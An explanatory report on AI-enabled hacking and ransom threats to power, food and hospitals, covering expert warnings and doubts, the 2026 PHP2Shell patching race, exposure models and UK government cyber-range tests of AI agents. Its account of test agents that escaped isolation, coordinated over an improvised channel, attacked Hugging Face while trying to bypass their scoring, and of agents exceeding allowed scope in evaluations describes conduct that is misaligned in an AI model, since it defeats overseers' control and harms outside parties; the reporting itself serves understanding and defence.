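# AI-Driven Hacking and Ransom Attacks on Power, Food and Hospitals

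## The scenario and what would have to be true

In an AI-driven ransom attack on society, an AI would find weaknesses in computer networks faster than people could repair them and take control of systems that society depends on, such as power, food distribution and hospitals. A demand for money would follow. Nobody has carried out such an attack, but criminals have extorted single hospitals and companies for years by locking up their data. Since 2025, some have done so with the help of AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Computer security experts disagree about whether the full scenario will ever happen.

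### A clinic with locked records

A medical clinic might keep its appointments, prescriptions and test results on a back-office server whose software has a vulnerability. This is a flaw that lets someone do things the owner did not intend, such as read files without a password. Before anyone can use the flaw to get in, someone has to notice odd behaviour in the software, work out whether it is dangerous or just a bug, and build an exploit, a method or program that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. An honest finder then drafts a fix and reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes this sequence and says language models have made these steps much cheaper and quicker. Many more reports now reach the maintainers, who still have to evaluate each one.

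The maintainers release a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it does not protect the clinic until somebody installs it there. The exposure window is the time between the first working exploit and the installation of the patch on a given machine. At a clinic whose IT contractor comes once a month, this window can last weeks even if the maintainers release the patch quickly. Attackers can sometimes use a vulnerability before any patch exists, in which case it is called a zero-day and prompt patching does not help against it.

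Once inside, the attackers run ransomware, software that makes data or systems unusable until the victim pays for the key. The receptionist finds a ransom note instead of the day's appointments. If the attackers copied the records first, they can also threaten to publish them unless the clinic pays, which is called data extortion. A good backup lets the clinic restore its records without the key, but it doesn't stop the attackers from publishing their copies. The clinic may have to close even though no medical device has failed, because the staff cannot look up a patient's allergies or last blood test. Something similar happened on a larger scale in February 2026, when ransomware led the University of Mississippi's hospital system to close all its clinics, as Axios noted in *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026).

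Waterworks, power stations and food plants also have operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as pumps, breakers and production lines rather than office work. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the switching, turning pumps, valves and machines on and off. Operators tend to patch this equipment slowly because an update may mean halting the process.

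Someone who wants to attack a thousand clinics instead of one can save labour with either a worm or an AI agent. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser, and it can adjust when the next clinic's network differs from the last. Researchers measure how well agents do this on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attackers or defenders.

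### Five conditions

For the clinic's bad week to become a ransom on society, five things would have to be true:

1. The AI gets in before people have repaired the flaws it uses.
2. It can do so on many networks at once.
3. The intrusion stops something people need.
4. The attacker can credibly offer to restore it.
5. The victims pay.

For this scenario to occur, an attack must spread beyond one network, stop essential services, and leave the attacker able to restore them. If any of these conditions is missing, the event is less serious. An attack that stays on one network is ordinary ransomware, and one that stops nothing essential is theft or spying. If the attacker cannot restore what has stopped, the attack is sabotage, and the victims have little reason to pay.

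If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time. They are not independent, so the figure only illustrates how a scenario with a plausible first step can still be unlikely as a whole. An AI that outpaces repair on one network will probably outpace it on similar ones, which makes spread more likely. Other conditions conflict, because greater damage makes people need a system back more urgently but also makes the attacker's offer to restore it less believable. Negotiating a ransom also takes time, and the attacker would have to keep control of the systems throughout while defenders across the country search for it.

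The condition about repair is most likely to hold where defenders are slowest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, cites a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. They found that when both sides invest little, further investment tends to help the attacker, and that the advantage shifts to the defender only when investment is already high. The clinic with the monthly contractor is at the low end of that range, unlike a large bank.

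It also matters who is behind the demand. In most of the evidence, people use AI as a tool. Criminals want money, while states more often want access or disruption and may have no use for a ransom. An AI that attacks or extorts without any person having told it to is a separate case.

The clearest real example of such an attack dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, when the agents found an unknown vulnerability in the system meant to isolate them. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, the independent evaluator METR later found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised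 message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face described more than 17,000 separate actions, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The agents were mainly trying to manipulate or bypass the scoring of their test, and they did not ask anyone for money. AIs that demand a ransom on their own account still appear only in written scenarios.

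### The warnings

The most official warning came on 22 June 2026 from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six heads of the countries' cyber security agencies signed the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which is on the website of the US National Security Agency (NSA). They expected the most capable AI models to exceed the industry's own forecasts, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They were mainly concerned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, and argued that slow patching is especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles. They told executives to assume that breaches will occur.

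The signatories admitted that their remedies were old ones: disconnecting what need not be online, patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting who has access, and rehearsing the response. They published no figures or cases with the statement, so outsiders have to take its urgency partly on trust, though the agencies may well know things they cannot publish.

Two months later, on 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. More than 100 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft; SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* put the number at nearly 130. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and said hospitals, water treatment plants and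 internet infrastructure were at risk. They wanted governments to pay to defend essential services that lack staff or budget, and AI companies to give under-resourced defenders money, training and access to capable models.

Many of the signatories sell what the letter recommends. OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI models, and CrowdStrike, Check Point and Cloudflare sell security. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments from those who signed. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI did make offers alongside the letter, including subsidised access to its Daybreak Cyber models for public bodies, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure. These offers are useful, but they are also a way to win customers. There is also evidence against a purely commercial motive. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic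 and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists insurers and banks among the signatories, and banks mostly buy protection. The Five Eyes agencies, which have no product to sell, had given much the same timetable in June.

The most detailed descriptions of a major AI-enabled attack come from February 2026, when Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what one would look like. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was the most certain: "I think it's going to happen, that's assured." He expected it within one year, or perhaps five. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, compared the possible effect to several nuclear bombs and feared that AI would let attackers disable backup systems along with the main ones. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, worried most about hospitals. He thought it was "a very small step"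 from existing misuse to asking a model to find vulnerable hospitals and take them offline.

Others in the group expected something narrower. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected the big attack to hit one industry or a few targets, because nobody would waste their best weapons on everything at once. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, foresaw "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy." Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described a group with a second-rate model losing control of its agents, which then hit something poorly protected, such as water or food. In Axios' *The Big One*, the article version of the survey, the experts generally thought accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate strike. An accident of that kind could cut off the water supply with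 nobody able to restore it in exchange for a ransom.

Ransom is nearly absent from all three warnings. The agencies and the companies wrote about break-ins and how they spread, and the former officials also wrote about blackouts and closed hospitals. None of them argued that an attacker could restore the services that had stopped, or that a society would pay.

### The doubts

Transformer published *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* in about September 2025, shortly after Anthropic reported in late August that criminals had used Claude for large-scale data theft and extortion. John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for Governance of AI, used history to argue for calm. NotPetya, which may be the costliest cyberattack on record, cost $10 billion, and very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. Halstead also thought that attacking critical infrastructure requires very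 high skill, because it involves many different tasks and a lot of independent action in unfamiliar systems. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security firm ESET, thought the world was "far from a standalone AI model" that could act without a human giving it a purpose.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, was not worried either. He said early attempts to have an AI break into a network on its own had produced results that were "not zero, but they're not great." He argued that attackers and defenders can both use AI to find vulnerabilities, but a defender who finds one fixes it for good, and in time software makers will catch most flaws before release. Even so, he found the years before that point "kind of scary." The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, the article's one firm dissenter, in effect answered Halstead. She argued that new kinds of systems have no record of damage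 to judge by, so a reassuring history may only make people feel safer than they are.

Several of these premises have not lasted. Jánošík's has held up worst, because testers gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face a purpose but nobody gave them that target. Schneier's remark about weak results is also out of date. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and newer models have gone further. Schneier's tone also changed quickly. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) described a "tipping point on the horizon". The following July, the same site's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argued that people would share freely available models without guardrails, and that having the big companies' models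 report malicious users might gain a few months at best.

The article treated PromptLock, which ESET had announced as the first AI-powered ransomware, as a sign of trouble. PromptLock turned out to be a New York university's research project that no criminal had used, which supports the doubters, although a real AI-run ransomware attack, JadePuffer, followed in July 2026. Halstead's account of damages still holds for the past. Defenders are still expected to gain in the long run, but that does little to help a clinic during the exposure window.

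Some newer doubts apply even if AI is good at hacking. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argued in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attackers automated most of their work decades ago and do not need AI for the rest. The average time they take to move from a first foothold to other machines fell to 29 minutes in 2025, but it had been falling since before ChatGPT existed. Criminals succeed often enough without AI, and can buy ready-made services for less than it costs to maintain their own AI. Hutchins also stressed that Mythos Preview failed seven times in ten on an undefended network, and estimated that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. Later models have made that part of his argument out of date. His argument about criminals' habits is stronger, and it bears on who would bother to attempt the scenario.

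In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that hit Hugging Face might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked machines under one controller). *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, who once led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would last or how it would escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw no chance of the best models copying themselves into the wild, since they run only on machines that amount to supercomputers.

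Tait's point limits the scenario less than it first seems to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from OpenAI's test environment over an ordinary connection and did not need to move onto another machine. But somebody could switch off agents run this way, which is a serious weakness for an attacker waiting to collect a ransom. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training body, made a related point in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). He said that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep running, while a swarm needs models and computing power that somebody must pay for and that a commercial provider can cut off. Others Sabin interviewed doubted that one attack could cover so many dissimilar networks. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel answered that compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough for worldwide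 effects.

### Where the evidence lies

Three cases are evidence on whether an AI can break in before defenders repair the flaw. The first is the PHP emergency of October 2026, a race to patch software that much of the web runs on. The second is the UK government's tests of what AI can break into unaided. The third is JadePuffer, which is also evidence on the offer to restore, because an AI ran both the break-in and the extortion. WannaCry and NotPetya are the best evidence on whether an attack can reach many networks at once.

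Three sets of cases test whether an intrusion stops something people need: the 2026 attacks on electricity and water, the ransomware attacks on food companies such as the meat processor JBS, and the attacks on Change Healthcare and Ireland's health service. The hospital cases also test how much the attacker's decryption key helps once the victim has it. The Colonial Pipeline and Costa Rica attacks, along with laws against paying ransoms, bear on whether victims pay. In the written scenarios of an AI that extorts for itself, all five conditions must hold with no person behind the demand.

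## The race between attack and repair: the PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages when visitors request them. It runs on about 70% of the websites whose server language the survey service W3Techs can identify, including every site built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities, which researchers call PHP2Shell. Under some conditions, a stranger could use the vulnerabilities to run programs on a server without a password. AI-aided audits had found the flaws, and word leaked a day before the patches came out. Many people in the field expected a wave of hacked websites, but none followed. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether this had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

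The episode is a good test of the race because both sides had AI, the software was nearly everywhere, and several companies recorded when the attacks arrived.

### Two years to a patch

PHP's developers had partly known about one of the flaws since 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab did the first outside audit of PHP in years. While fixing a problem the audit found, a developer noticed that PHP could leave damaged data in memory when it ran out of space. Nobody could show how an attacker would use this. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many PHP add-ons. The team needed consensus to choose a fix and could not reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the developers, called the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security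 Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

The security firm Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing widely used software. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported an attack, developed from the 2024 memory problem, that could take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found another method of attack in August, and OpenAI found more in September.

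The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in 2026, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, rather than that scan, with making the full danger clear. It is therefore too simple to say that AI did in twelve days what people had failed to do in two years, and one AI search that finds nothing dangerous is weak evidence that software is safe. It is more worrying that two teams found the same flaw on the same day, 11 August. A third team with bad intentions could find it too, so keeping the flaw secret protects users for only a limited time.

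The repair took another 71 days, although several people worked on it full time and eventually through weekends. Nearly every request to a PHP server passes through the code that had to change, so a careless fix could have broken a large part of the web. The developers were also receiving more and more other reports. Between 1 July and mid-October they published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helped them sort the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

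### The leak and the release

People who find a software flaw and the maintainers who fix it normally keep it quiet until a patch is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The PHP maintainers also worked with the biggest web hosts for weeks so that those companies would have the fix before the public. On 20 October they gave everyone else a day's notice of the release. They did not say what the flaws were or which versions had them, and they reserved the right to release early if details got out, as Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*.

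A pseudonymous user posted some of the details on the Hacker News forum that day. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reported that French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could patch them. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to theirs. These organisations interrupted their own services before anyone had broken in, although they could restore them whenever they chose.

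Amazon runs decoy servers that look vulnerable and record what visitors try on them. On 17 October, four days before the patches, one of them recorded an even earlier attempt to use the flaws, from an address belonging to an anonymising service. Amazon could not tell how the sender knew about them. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggested that skilled attackers might have stolen the details or found the bugs themselves. More attempts, apparently from several groups, reached Amazon's decoys about twelve hours before the patches were released.

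The security company OffSeq recorded its first suspicious request about sixteen hours before the patches. In two days, its decoys received such requests from only nine internet addresses, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). That is a small number for flaws in such common software, but a small set of decoys receives only a tiny fraction of internet traffic. The decoys were also too simple to break into, so they could only record attempts. Amazon likewise could not say whether the attempts it saw would have worked on real servers.

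### Why a patch helps attackers

Publishing a patch protects the people who install it and helps attackers against everyone else. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the changed lines show where the flaw was and often what kind of mistake caused it. An attacker still has to write a working exploit, but no longer has to search millions of lines for the flaw. The comparison takes more skill when a company doesn't publish its source code, because only the finished program is available. AI models are good at this kind of comparison, so that difficulty delays attackers less and less.

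Cloudflare, an internet company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince. That is roughly a hundredfold increase in the hourly rate. The number of attempts reached hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

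Comparing code cannot explain all of that. Several researchers published demonstration exploits that anyone could copy, and the news drew many people to the flaws. Prince was also counting attempts, whether or not they succeeded. A single machine can send thousands of useless requests in a few minutes, and some senders may have been researchers looking for vulnerable servers. Amazon's researchers warned at the time that attackers were exploiting the flaws widely, but they too were describing requests that reached their sensors.

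### What the attackers achieved

By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner writing in the second week, thought that none of the public exploits worked. Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and kept them private. Sanabria attributed the calm to luck, because these particular flaws were very hard to exploit. Whittaker agreed but also gave some credit to the early work with the big hosts.

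A more serious case came to light at the end of the month. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations, and that the Israeli security firm Dream had uncovered a campaign by a suspected Chinese group. The group started with about 19,000 internet-visible firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of a network, and narrowed them to 240 by location and software version. It broke into 24 of these, mostly on 23 and 24 October.

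On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the group only left itself a way back in. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation connected to the US government, and there the attackers also collected passwords and a full list of the network's users. One firewall crashed during the attack and never came back online. Such a loss matters less to spies than to extortionists, who can't charge a victim for restoring equipment they have permanently broken.

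AI probably helped the group. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), from The Hacker News, a news site unrelated to the forum, puts the number of machines at 25. It describes traces of Anthropic's Claude Code and of an attack tool that used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream also found nearly 40 scripts whose style suggested that an AI had helped write them. Two or three days after the patches, the group had an exploit tailored to one product and was using it. The evidence doesn't show how long this work would have taken without AI.

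The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, but the PHP project publishes patches only for version 8.2 and later, so the firewalls' owners could not simply install the October release. They had to wait for the manufacturer to adapt the fix to its product.

Owners who installed the October release immediately still had more patching to do. Two days after that release, somebody made another dangerous PHP flaw public. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers did not announce a patch for it until November, so the flaw was public for nearly four weeks before a fix was available. On 19 November the maintainers patched seven critical flaws, including one that existed because the first PHP2Shell fix was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Another flaw was reported four days later and is described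 in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

The response to the PHP emergency looks reasonable given what people knew at the time. Many of the sites that closed on 20 October were probably in little danger that day, because hardly anyone could make the exploit work. But their owners couldn't have known that, and the firewall campaign shows that at least one group got it working within days. It is also hard to tell whether early patching prevented a disaster or none was coming. Much of the protection came from how hard the exploit was to write, and AI is making exploits easier to write.

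### How fast each side moves

Three annual reports put numbers on the race in general, but they start and stop the clock at different points.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimated in *M-Trends 2026* that the average time to exploit, measured from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, was about minus seven days. In other words, exploitation began on average about a week before the patch. The average covers only flaws that were exploited, and a few zero-days that spies used quietly for months can lower it a lot, so it is a poor measure of how quickly a typical criminal reacts to a typical patch.

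VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, reports in its *State of Exploitation 2026* that about 29% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in 2025 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they received a public catalogue entry. For the other 71% or so, the first sign came later, so defenders had at least some warning. The 29% figure only approximates the share of zero-days, because the catalogue entry and the patch may come out on different days.

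Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully patched only about a quarter of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited, which are the ones they have the most reason to fix. The median time to fully patch them was 43 days. For the PHP flaws, the government gave federal agencies about a week after the patches were released.

The attackers' time to exploit the PHP flaw was minus four days if measured to the first attempt on Amazon's decoy, and plus two or three days if measured to the firewall break-ins. Repair is harder to time. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* tracks repairs daily, counting a service as patched when a scan first finds it on a fixed version. Some suppliers copy a fix into an old version without changing the version number, so this count can miss machines that are safe.

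### A model of exposure

A simple model shows how much it would help to patch faster. Suppose every *h* days, half of the machines still open to attack receive the patch. After *t* days, the share still open is 2^(−t/h). The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the PHP emergency.

| Day of the attack | Share open if *h* = 30 | Share open if *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 93% |
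| 10 | 79% | 50% |
| 21 | 62% | 23% |
| 30 | 50% | 13% |

Total exposure is the sum of the days that each machine stays open. The average machine stays open for about 1.44 × *h* days, which is 43 days when *h* is 30 and 14 days when *h* is 10, so patching three times as fast cuts total exposure by two thirds. This helps a lot against an ordinary criminal who attacks at some point in the following months, but it barely helps against an attacker who is ready on the first day, when 93% of the machines are still open instead of 98%.

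The table also shows that fast patchers lose the most when AI speeds up the writing of exploits. They had been relying on attackers being slow, perhaps without realising it. Suppose an attacker used to need three weeks to build an exploit and now needs a day. The share of machines within reach rises from 23% to 93% among fast patchers, and from 62% to 98% among slow ones.

Giving the patch to some users early works better against a first-day attack than speeding up patching after release. If hosts that run half of all the machines install it before the public release, at most half of the machines are vulnerable on day one, however slowly the rest are patched. To match that through speed alone, half of all owners would have to install the patch within a day. The PHP maintainers' weeks of quiet work with the large hosts therefore make sense, even though each extra person told the secret might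 leak it.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that every machine eventually receives the patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If a tenth of the machines can never get a patch, the share still open falls towards 10% and stays there until the owners replace those machines. The model also gives a forgotten hobby site the same weight as a hospital's appointment system, although the difference would matter a great deal to an extortionist.

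### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Those who think attackers gain can point to the amount of unfinished repair work. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

Anthropic's own records suggest that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Under Project Glasswing, the company gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software, and it keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.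 Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the reports may have been recent, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. The details of an unfixed flaw are usually secret, so an attacker would have to find it again, but the double discovery of the PHP flaw suggests that this is easier than it sounds.

Attackers may also be using AI against well-defended targets. US officials suspect that hackers linked to China used an AI-powered framework called ARTEX in recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, as Bosch (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*. Even if the officials are right, the hackers might have succeeded without ARTEX.

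The most encouraging figure for defenders is the share of recorded flaws that attackers ever use, which VulnCheck puts at about 1.4%, much the same as before the surge. Most of the flaws AI finds are apparently too minor or too awkward for criminals to bother with, so a defender who patches the right few hundred first can ignore most of the others for a while. But the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, which implies that security teams have to deal with roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from about 700 the year before.

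Defenders can also get the strongest tools first if AI companies limit who may use them. A defender with early access can find a flaw, repair it and distribute the patch before attackers have a comparable model. This advantage lasts only until similar models become freely available, and it goes to organisations with staff who can use the tools. AI can write patches as well as find flaws, which should help with the backlog. The PHP developers' experience suggests that this help is limited at present, because the hard part was choosing a change that would not break other people's software, and their first fix was incomplete despite their care.

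The most promising development avoids the race by proving that certain flaws are absent. In October, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof rules out a type of failure for every input within stated limits, while a test covers only the inputs tried. Even an attacker with a better AI cannot find a flaw that a proof has ruled out. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) compares this work with the verification of seL4, a small operating system core, which took 20 person-years.

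One of the proofs covers only memory errors in simple test programs built from a single library, for inputs up to a set size. It does not cover stolen passwords or badly configured servers. The 123 libraries are also a small part of the software that a hospital or a power company runs.

Schneier's argument that defenders win in the end, because a flaw they fix stays fixed, still looks right for software whose owners update it quickly. A large web host can use AI to look for flaws, then test the patch overnight and install it on a million machines by morning, while a small organisation may take weeks to install the same patch. AI has made flaws much easier to find and somewhat easier to fix, but it has done little to help with installation, when somebody has to restart the machine. For the next few years, AI will probably widen the gap between well-run and badly run networks more than it favours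 attackers or defenders everywhere. This is bad for the services that society depends on, because many of them have badly run networks.

### The equipment that waits longest

A web host can send visitors to a second server while it patches the first, but a water plant may have only one controller for a pump, and a chemical plant can need days to stop and restart safely. Engineers at such plants therefore save updates for a planned maintenance stop. If the stop comes once a year, a patch released on a random date waits six months on average, and about 92% of the machines are still open to attack 30 days after its release. Engineers also have good reason to test a patch first, since a hurried one can cause an outage.

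The age of industrial equipment adds to the problem, because it often lasts 15 or 20 years, much longer than its software is usually supported. When support ends, the owner can pay for new equipment or keep running the old equipment without further patches. Sanabria pointed out that PHP is in old routers, storage devices and office appliances, practically anything designed between 2000 and 2015 that has a web page for its settings. Many owners do not know their devices contain PHP.

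Hospitals have a further difficulty because they usually cannot alter medical devices themselves. The manufacturer has to adapt the patch, check that the scanner or infusion pump still works safely and supply the new version. Hospital staff then have to find the device, which may be in use on a ward, and take it out of service. Testing and scheduling account for much of the delay, though people often blame regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration has said since 2016 that manufacturers generally do not need its advance approval for changes that only improve security.

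John Gallagher of the device-security company Viakoo warned after the firewall campaign that attackers could use the same scanning methods to find operational technology exposed to the internet. Sanabria thought equipment containing PHP was at low risk as long as outsiders could not reach it. Keeping machines off the internet is the more realistic defence when they will stay unpatched for months or years. This defence fails when attackers get into the office network that staff use to manage the equipment.

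## What AI can break into unaided: the UK government's network tests

The hackers who broke into the PHP firewalls used AI for part of the job, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, measures what AI agents can do without human help by letting them attack cyber ranges. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range in every run they completed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, cost $168.

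### How the institute runs a test

AISI gives an agent a computer with ordinary hacking tools and a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agent works alone, often for many hours, until it succeeds or the run ends. AISI measures the agent's effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. An agent may take a different route each time, so AISI usually runs each test five to fifteen times per model.

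AISI keeps the agents' machines separate from the rest of its systems, but in one exercise of 122 runs with seven models, it gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. OpenAI disclosed that agents went beyond the scope of the test in 19 cases during an AISI evaluation that began on 25 July. Two cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The agents' instructions had listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

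AISI got most of its early 2026 results from The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small company with weak defences. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine groups, including scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI scores partial progress, so it can still measure an agent that gets stuck halfway. It estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

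The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own accounts and administrators, so control of one part does not automatically give control of the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run security software that looks for attacks. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

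An agent starts on Zero Energy with a connection to the network but no account on it. To succeed, it must gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network, which it proves by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal, and its designers could not be sure that one existed, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

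### From April to December

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, and did so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

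OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the same range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. If so, an AI company can't prevent this ability just by not teaching its models to hack.

AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, built around industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. A newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

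| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

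EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. With so few runs, the rise from three to six successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck, and even twelve successes out of twelve is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is much harder to attribute to chance.

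GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and used 73 million tokens, fewer tokens than AISI had allowed Mythos Preview for each attempt on the easier network. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

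The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It suggests that defenders cannot rely on blocking known attack methods.

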